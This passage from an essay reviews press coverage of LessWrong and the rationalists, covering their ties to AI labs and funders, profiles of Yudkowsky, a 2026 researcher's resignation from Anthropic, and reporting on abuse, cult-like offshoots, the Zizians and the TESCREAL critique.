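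For Altman, at least, the claim comes from his own statements. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever humans can), had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He also wrote, at least partly as a taunt, that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the technology. Semafor reported that Altman's Twitter profile once read "eliezer yudkowsky fan fiction account".

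Altman nevertheless built what Yudkowsky had begged people not to build, and rationalists told Chivers they feared that he was only paying lip service to the danger. One said that Altman had never spoken to Yudkowsky. That seems unlikely, since Altman had posted a photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and Grimes nine months earlier.

Reporters support the claim that the forum influenced the companies' staff mostly by naming people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend), came from Yudkowsky's institute. Ian Duncan's essay "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), places the forum's disciples in the leading labs, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. 404 Media found some evidence of deliberate recruitment in a $28,000 grant in 2019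 to give Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story to winners of mathematics olympiads. It also cited a survey of effective altruists in which 5 percent of those who had discovered the movement through a book named that one. None of these articles includes a survey of the companies' employees, which a reporter would need to say how much of the industry came from these circles.

Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) describes how ideas can spread when wealthy funders pay for research on the problems they consider urgent and offer prizes for code and papers that address them. A young researcher could take up the community's questions this way without reading the Sequences.

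The best-documented link between LessWrong and the AI companies is their shared funders. Peter Thiel, whom Nitasha Tiku identified in 2012 as the largest donor to Yudkowsky's institute, was among the donors OpenAI named when it launched in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and has given heavily to the same institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also invested in Anthropic. After the exchange collapsed, the Guardian reported that FTX's administrators wanted back about $5 million that had gone to Lightcone, LessWrong's owner.

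These payments show that a few rich people backed both sides, but not that the donors shared the forum's views or that their money gave the forum any influence over the companies. According to Huxiu's version of Duncan's essay, Thiel, for example, now counts AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, as soldiers of the Antichrist. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have since invested far more in OpenAI and Anthropic than any of the early donors did.

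In the same Semafor article, Chivers answered the idea that the industry's fears began on LessWrong. He noted that I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, more than a decade before Yudkowsky was born. Albergotti (2026) went back further in another Semafor article, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, and credited science-fiction writers with the start of AI safety research. Chivers claimed only that the old worry had become more specific and had "coalesced" around LessWrong and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That account is fair, since the forum developed Good's remark and a stock science-fiction plot into a detailed argument about goals that a programmer could accept or reject.

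Chivers also pointed to people outside the community who found the danger plausible, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists. He cited Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent. In the same article, Yann LeCun, usually ranked with Hinton and Bengio, called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

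### Two New Yorker articles

Grace also appears in the opening scene of *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), the best-known feature on the community from these years. She was making dinner for six in her Berkeley apartment and had broken the job into very small steps on a whiteboard. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who worked on Android, had come over early, dressed in black. When Marantz asked how they knew each other, Crowley said they had crossed paths for years as part of "the scene". Marantz then described a small world of group houses and long arguments, whose members had debated for two decades whether AI would save humanity or end it.

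Marantz also covered their opponents' views. *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), a reader's summary, describes the two camps. People who want to slow AI down are "safetyists", "decelerationists" or, in darker moods, "doomers". The "effective accelerationists" want to speed it up. They regard the talk of extinction as mass hysteria and expect interstellar travel and the end of disease if the worriers get out of the way. Marantz did not side with either camp, and effective altruists who had expected worse found the article honest, balanced and even funny.

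Crowley was less pleased, and published a response complaining that Marantz had focused on the people he interviewed rather than their ideas. This is a reasonable complaint even about an even-handed article, since readers could learn what Grace cooked and roughly how frightened her guests were without becoming much better able to judge whether the guests were right. But Marantz was writing a portrait of a subculture, and few magazine portraits of any subculture would escape the same complaint.

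Four days later the New Yorker published an article that did discuss ideas from the forum, "Can an A.I. Make Plans?" by the computer scientist Cal Newport. It began with a LessWrong post by Adam Yedidia, who had found that the newer version of ChatGPT could play a decent game of chess if prompted properly. Newport called LessWrong "a Web forum" and, without mentioning group houses or the basilisk, went on to discuss what the result implied about language models and planning. Unlike most of what the press has reported about LessWrong, Yedidia's claim was one that readers could check themselves with a chatbot and a chessboard.

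### Yudkowsky's book and his profile in the Times

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which expanded the argument of the Time essay into a book for general readers. A few days earlier, the New York Times had profiled Yudkowsky under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". The profile, reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter at their first meeting that there is a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him. "I didn't take it personally," the reporter wrote. The profile called Yudkowsky a central figure in the history of AI and Silicon Valley's version of "a doomsday preacher".

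Some reviewers wrote more about the author than the argument. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it for the Times, was reminded of a Scientology manual, and likened the experience to being stuck with irritating students who had just taken mushrooms for the first time. Watkins thought that Yudkowsky had mixed up an old obsession with death and a new fear of a "techno-deity". Metz had published an article on the community as a kind of religion that summer. The Argument's reviewer rejected this approach in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, writing that when a book claims everyone will die if the AI companies succeed, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

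Reviewers who did take up that question disagreed about the book, and closeness to the community did not guarantee a favourable review. Collier, whose *More Was Possible* appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with many rationalist readers, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explained. Transformer's reviewer thought it should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian, who has no obvious tie to the forum, was among the most favourable. He allowed that Yudkowsky's near-certainty might be "a kind of hysterical monomania", or might come from having thought about the problem for most of his adult life, and urged everyone with an interest in the future to read the book. Lawfare's reviewer cited a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky had called survival "unattainable", and remarked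 that his pessimism had hardly changed while AI had changed a great deal.

By then journalists were using "doomer" for many people who had little to do with Yudkowsky. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces an MIT Technology Review feature based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. It describes doomers as a "small but influential community", though it notes that many of them would prefer another name. Politicians also used the word. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

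### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that people at Anthropic really believed AI could kill everyone, and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

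Most large outlets presented Coxon as an insider who had seen something alarming. Booth (2026) interviewed him for Time the next day in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same evening, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on what his decision to leave had cost him, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) led with his remark that AI development did not look so different from "Terminator". Within a week, Perrigo (2026) covered the industry's growing alarm for Time in *The AI Tipping Point*. None of these headlines mentions LessWrong, the rationalists or effective altruism. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* came closest, with the word "Doomsayer".

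In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explained the resignation by the companies' situation rather than anyone's background. Stanciuc argued that people at each company think the risk is real, but each company keeps going because it expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it stops. Newport, whose 2024 article had drawn on the forum, disputed the warning itself in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence.

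In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that the press had missed the real story. He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before joining the labs and timed his departure with the movement's help, rather than an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. Ben Goertzel has a stake in the debate, having worked for years to build artificial general intelligence and once served as research director of Yudkowsky's institute.

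Goertzel's evidence is weaker than his title suggests. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that, Goertzel said, has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. Goertzel also said that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which is the movement's largest source of money. He took that figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, and admitted that it was "online gossip at this point", since the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public. If the scholarship is genuine, Coxon probably knew the movement's ideas before he worked on large AI models, but it would not show that anyone organised his resignation. To argue that someone did, Goertzel relied on the long-standing advice of a careers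 charity, 80,000 Hours, that people should take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and on Coxon's statement to Time that he hoped to go on informing the public about AI.

Goertzel has a point about testimony. A researcher who became afraid because of what he saw at Anthropic provides new evidence, whereas one who arrived afraid is partly repeating an argument he had already accepted. But Coxon's claim that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone does not depend on how he came to believe it, and Hubinger confirmed the claim. Hubinger had come from Yudkowsky's institute, so his agreement is good evidence of what people at Anthropic think but weaker evidence that they are right.

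Duncan's essay was about that overlap, and tied Coxon's warning directly to LessWrong. Duncan traced the loudest warnings about AI to a 25-year-old subculture. The essay described a ceremony about the possible end of humanity, held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, with a live band, a choir of 28 and nearly five hundred people gathered. Many of them worked for organisations trying either to build AI or to contain it. According to Huxiu's summary, the people who assess the danger and the people they assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules to keep their interests separate. Duncan accepted that Coxon might well be sincere, but called for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of safety findings and oversight from outside the circle.

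## Coverage of the rationalists as a religion, a cult or a danger

The New York Times had already described the solstice ceremony in Duncan's essay. In its August 2025 article, Cade Metz cited the previous winter's gathering as one sign that the rationalists had founded something close to a religion. Other journalists preferred the word "cult", which the New York Observer had raised and partly withdrawn in 2012.

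Articles like these often conflate three charges that need different evidence. To show that the rationalists' beliefs rest on faith, a reporter would have to find them holding a belief with no argument for it, or keeping one after the evidence had turned against it. Songs and holy days are irrelevant to this charge. To show that the group controls its members, a reporter would need evidence that it does things like cut them off from outsiders or punish those who complain, and the best sources are former members and internal documents. To show that the community shelters harmful people or ideas, a reporter would need to establish who knew about them, when, and how they responded.

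### Metz at Lighthaven

Metz (2025), in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, called Lighthaven a "temple" and described its rose bushes, statues and stained glass. People meet there every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". At the solstice, singers praised technology from the Stone Age onwards, and then the master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, warned that if humanity failed, "100 percent of the children will die", and so would everyone else. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology at Villanova University, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of this applied, though her definition would also fit many universities.

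Metz's strongest quotation came from Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who wrote a book on technology as a new religion. Epstein pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the lives transformed by the group's "eccentric vision", asked "how much more cult-y" it would have to be to count as a cult, and answered "not much". Money and influence show that a group is powerful, but they are little evidence of how it treats its members. Epstein also said that cultish religions distract people from present problems with "some fantastical future", which assumes that the future in question is fantastical. A few paragraphs earlier, the Times article had mentioned sexual harassment in group houses, an interest in race science and the FTX fraud in quick succession, without much evidence for any of the three charges.

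Lightcone gave a more mundane account of the building in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations. Lightcone's head explained that LessWrong's users had said they most needed collaborators and good feedback, so Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. He also wrote that the harm done by the wider community was probably comparable in size to the good, "with unclear overall sign".

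Zack M. Davis, who had questioned Metz about Slate Star Codex the year before, met him again eight days after the article appeared and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis first objected to a sentence about the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I.", which he thought would have been just as informative without the adjective. Metz replied that he was writing for laypeople and that members of the community used stronger language about themselves. Davis thought the audio commentary was worse, because Metz had said in it that there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain and called the idea "an argument based on faith".

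Davis answered that these people had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument. He said a reporter might think the arguments wrong, quote experts who rejected them, or even suspect that the writers were deluding themselves, but an uncertain argument was different from a leap of faith. Metz said he hadn't used the phrase "leap of faith", though he had used it a minute or two earlier. His main defence was that nobody knew how to build such a machine, yet some people were promising one within a year or two, and readers needed to hear about that gap.

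As an example of hard evidence, Davis cited a finding by the research group METR that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long they would take a human, was doubling every seven months. Metz pointed out that METR had also found that AI slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. He also called the trend logarithmic rather than exponential, which is a mistake, since anything that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially.

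This doubt was reasonable in August 2025, but later evidence has badly weakened it. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, as Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. These results don't show that AI will kill anyone, but they do make "no hard evidence" a poor description of the case for machines that match human abilities.

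Davis's other objection concerned Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI and has put his independent estimate of the existential threat above 50 percent. Davis said Hinton "clearly isn't getting this" from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and asked how the fear could then be a religious idea that rationalists had spread. Metz, who had broken the news of Hinton's departure, replied that he had challenged Hinton at the time and that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him. He also insisted that the community had "driven a lot of what is happening here". Both points are true, but neither answers Davis. They are reasons to call the claim disputed and to write about the rationalists' influence on the industry. Hinton's example shows that a person can arrive at the fear without the texts and rituals that Metz described, though it doesn't prove the fear correct.

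One commenter on the interview suggested that the two men also understood the words differently. To many rationalists, "near-religious" means unsupported by evidence, whereas a religious reader of the Times might think it describes concerns that are grave, morally demanding and shared by a close community. That may excuse the adjective, but "based on faith" is harder to excuse, because Metz had just said in the same sentence that the evidence was missing. If he wanted to argue that evidence could not change the belief, he would have done better to examine how little Yudkowsky's pessimism had changed over the years, as Lawfare's reviewer did a few weeks later.

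### Abuse and breakdown

The most serious reporting on how the community treats its members had appeared two years earlier in Ellen Huet's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse* (Bloomberg Businessweek, March 2023). Huet interviewed eight women "at all levels of the community", who described sexual harassment and abuse as distressingly common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five women accused men in the community of sexual assault or misconduct. One said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, she lost job offers and speaking engagements, and that others told her such allegations harmed AI safety. Sonia Joseph, who later spoke warmly to Metz about her summer at Lighthaven, told Huet that when she was 22, a start-up founder of about 40 had followed her home from dinner and insisted on staying the night.

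Huet explained why these women could lose so much by complaining. Many of them found their friends, housing and parties in the same Bay Area circle, which included founders, investors and researchers who could help or hurt a career in AI. Belief in a coming catastrophe made the problem worse. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist who had dropped out of a mathematics doctorate and given up planning for retirement, told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if they think it will help prevent the end of the world.

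The article also reported several psychotic breakdowns and two suicides, in 2018 and 2021. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, spent three weeks in hospital in 2017 with the delusion that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. In a post on LessWrong, Taylor acknowledged taking psychedelics but also blamed a job that sometimes involved imagining extreme torture by AI. It is very difficult to tell from one case how much the job contributed.

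The best-documented case concerns Brent Dill, a volunteer at CFAR, the nonprofit that runs the rationality workshops. In 2018 two former partners, who were 19 and about half his age when they were with him, accused him of using drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sexual situations. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its inquiry into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and said he "should be seen as an ally". After an outcry, CFAR called this response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. Dill did not respond to Huet. Whatever happened in private, CFAR's own documents show that an institution central to the community put his usefulness ahead of a proper inquiry. Most of the other allegations rest on the women's testimony.

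Members of the community argued about the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*. One accused Huet of leaving out dates, which made old incidents seem ongoing, and said the community had since shut out some of the men. The complaint about dates is fair, but the same commenter also claimed that no researcher at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade, which is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account. Others replied that accused men still had defenders, and that CFAR had stood by Dill until the public objected.

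The most useful reply pointed out that a woman whose friends believed her and expelled the man has less to fear from giving a reporter identifying details, while a woman who faced retaliation has good reason to stay anonymous. The cases that outsiders can check may therefore make the community look more responsive than it was. Another commenter noted that some anonymous women might never have complained to anyone in the community, in which case it could not have ignored their complaints. Eight interviews can show that the problem was real and that complaints sometimes went badly wrong, but not whether abuse was more common in this community than in other young, mostly male circles with money and shared houses.

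Huet's reporting describes a loose social scene in which influential people could do a lot of damage. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by Brennan that Asterisk published in the same month as Metz's article, is a better source for evidence of control in the stricter sense. Brennan, who was master of ceremonies at the solstice, is a rationalist and knew some of the interviewees socially, which probably made them more candid and may have made Brennan gentler. The essay draws on interviews with ten people associated with small groups on the community's fringe, including Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that Dill led, and Leverage Research, an independent organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology.

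At Leverage, researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on their employer for meals, transport and therapy. They "debugged" each other's minds in sessions that could last many hours. Some came to believe that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from person to person, and they eventually used occult rituals to fight rival factions. Interviewees from Leverage did not blame any one person. At Black Lotus, the trouble came from Dill. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to persuade the objector.

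Brennan found that groups did better when they had to deal with the outside world. Members of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive and getting programming jobs, while members of the dysfunctional groups described ten-hour conversations about one another's motives. Brennan put some of the blame on the Sequences, which seem to promise readers that a better way of thinking will solve their problems and let them help save the world. That promise attracts some people who badly want an authority to follow. But Brennan described Yudkowsky as distant from community organising and uninterested in running a cult, and called the wider community "remarkably functional".

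An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, suggested that the worst groups stay small because a cult that drives its members to extremes makes enemies and soon destroys itself. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that rationalists were any more dysfunctional than other people, and thought they were just more interesting to read about. Nobody has counted, so the interviewee could be right. Still, half a dozen such groups is a lot for a community of this size, and "cult" is a fair word for some of them, though not for the forum itself, which most of its readers only visit online.

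### The Guardian on Lighthaven

In June 2024, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that Lighthaven had hosted speakers with ties to racists and eugenicists at Manifest, a conference on prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events). The same article covered FTX's $5 million claim on Lightcone. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) repeated the story and stated the claim about the money as fact in its headline.

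Some of the Guardian's facts were wrong. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), a rebuttal by an attendee, pointed out that the article had mistaken Manifund, a grant programme, for a prediction market. The rebuttal also reported objections from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, that no FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven, that the article had got the ownership of the property wrong, and that he had never received the reporters' request for comment. The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections.

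The dispute over the building is about a $1 million deposit. By Habryka's account, Lightcone separately received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent almost all of it when the exchange collapsed. He said FTX had put up the deposit during the purchase and was due to get it back when the sale closed. The sale closed a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the money stayed with the title company. Metz reported in 2025 that the deposit had been returned as part of a court settlement. FTX therefore helped Lightcone secure the hotel but, if Habryka is right, did not pay for it. Habryka was less convincing on why Lightcone had ignored some of the administrators' letters. He said his lawyers had advised it, and that he now thought this "was kind of a mistake".

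The errors about money and ownership don't invalidate the complaint about the speakers. One speaker, Jonathan Anomaly, had written a paper called "Defending Eugenics", and another, Richard Hanania, had written for white nationalists under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Quillette replied that Anomaly uses "eugenics" for voluntary choices such as screening embryos, and that Hanania had apologised and changed his views. The Guardian should have reported both facts. Quillette's defence of the writer Razib Khan is weaker, because it complained that the Guardian had attacked him "not for anything he has written or said" but mentioned in the same sentence a letter he wrote to a white-nationalist website.

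Manifest's organisers said that they knew some guests held controversial views but had not invited them to talk about race and IQ. Lightcone rents Lighthaven to almost anyone who will pay enough. The guest list is therefore better evidence about the organisers than about LessWrong, though Yudkowsky, Alexander and many other rationalists were happy to attend. Several effective altruists were annoyed that their friends spent far more energy on the reporters' mistakes than on whether the controversial guests should have been on the programme.

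### The Zizians

The charge that rationalists harbored dangerous people became much more serious in January 2025, when a US Border Patrol agent died in a shooting in Vermont. Police linked the suspects to followers of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved in rationalist circles. Brennan describes these followers, the Zizians, as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) and says they have been linked to six violent deaths. Prosecutors accused Maximilian Snyder of murdering one of the dead, Curtis Lind, who was the main witness in a criminal case against several Zizians. These accusations had not led to convictions when the articles discussed here appeared.

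In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, the newsletter writer Max Read predicted at least two long magazine features within six months. Wired published Evan Ratliff's in February, after years of reporting. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) recommended it as a guide to an "explanatory minefield" that included timeless decision theory and Roko's basilisk, both from Yudkowsky's circle. Ratliff traced the Zizians to the Bay Area rationalists but also reported their grievances against the rationalists, including that the rationalists' plans for friendly AI ignored animal welfare.

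Christopher Beam's July article in the New York Times tied LaSota more closely to the forum. Beam wrote that she had started as "a typical Rationalist" who followed debates on LessWrong and devoured Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Forum members who had known her disputed the word "typical", though one admitted that she was quiet and that her dark robes had not stood out much at Bay Area parties. The Nation (2025) reported that LaSota began to argue with mainstream rationalists, attended fewer of their events, and then encouraged her followers to confront them. LessWrong and the community's meetups banned the group.

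Beam and Brennan disagree about how much ideas contributed to the violence. Beam thought the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental illness. Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory, according to which a person should always escalate when threatened. It seems distantly related to the argument that an agent who never gives in to blackmail will not attract any, but it is much more dangerous. Brennan notes that Snyder appears to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so pressure from a leader cannot easily explain what he is accused of doing. But Brennan admits to speculating, since the group has no former members to interview. The two explanations may be compatible, because a theory that requires retaliation would appeal to somebody who already wanted revenge.

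How the community's leaders behaved before the deaths matters more to the charge against it. According to SFist (2025), Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director, admitted that rationalist meetups had unwittingly been an ideal place for such a group to form, and said LaSota had manipulated vulnerable and isolated people. Yudkowsky told Beam that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of these turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". Both concede that the community gave LaSota an audience. Neither suggests that anyone protected her once she became threatening, and the ban is evidence that no one did. A headline such as Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* in Futurism obscures that difference by presenting her as a representative of a field that had thrown her out.

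When Metz's article on Lighthaven appeared a month after Beam's, SFist complained that it never mentioned the Zizians. SFist speculated, without offering evidence, that a rationalist in need of good publicity might have asked a favour of someone at the Times. Davis, by contrast, thought the article was unfairly hostile. SFist's complaint about the omission was reasonable, though, because Metz had quoted a chaplain on whether the whole community was nearly a cult but left out the offshoot that had given reporters the most reason to use the word.

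### One faith or several

Coverage returned to the rationalists' beliefs in March 2026, when Harper's published "Child's Play", an essay by Sam Kriss. In a passage quoted in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), Kriss wrote that rationalism was a major intellectual movement, a nerdy subculture or "a small network of friend groups and polycules", depending on whom you asked. He said that rationalists want to abandon every existing way of acquiring knowledge and rebuild from Bayes' theorem, and that they used the theorem to discover the threat from AI in the mid-2000s.

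The joke is funny but historically inaccurate. Kriss makes the rationalists sound like converts who received a revelation, but the Sequences borrow heavily from academic psychology, and Yudkowsky was worried about AI before he wrote them. It would be closer to the record to say that he taught other people how he reasoned about that worry.

Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* opened with a man throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. He had named Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that "only law can prevent extinction". The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies to move faster, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted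 a photograph of Charles Manson.

The philosopher Émile Torres considers Andreessen and Yudkowsky members of the same church. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The Guardian had used the term in its Lighthaven article. According to Torres, everyone in these movements hopes that AI will help humanity remake itself and colonise space. Doomers and accelerationists disagree about when it will be safe to build such AI, which Torres considers an internal dispute, or a "clash of eschatologies". Torres grew up evangelical, later joined the transhumanists, and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture and the freezing of the dead to a chance of resurrection.

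Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the framework "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Quillette had made a similar objection in 2024, comparing the framework to treating psychoanalysis and Austrian economics as one movement because both were popular in Vienna. Torres is right about the shared ancestry, since Yudkowsky once wrote of the singularity as something good that should be hurried along. But the parallels with Christianity show only that the beliefs resemble religious ones. A forecast that a machine could kill everyone can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be based on evidence about the machine.

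Brennan gave Religion News Service the most specific objection, which was that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. "That seems like an important disagreement to me", Brennan said. Brennan conceded some resemblance between the two groups, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. Brennan's own friends are also divided. Some work at Anthropic while others think the company is part of the problem, and at parties, Brennan said, "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".
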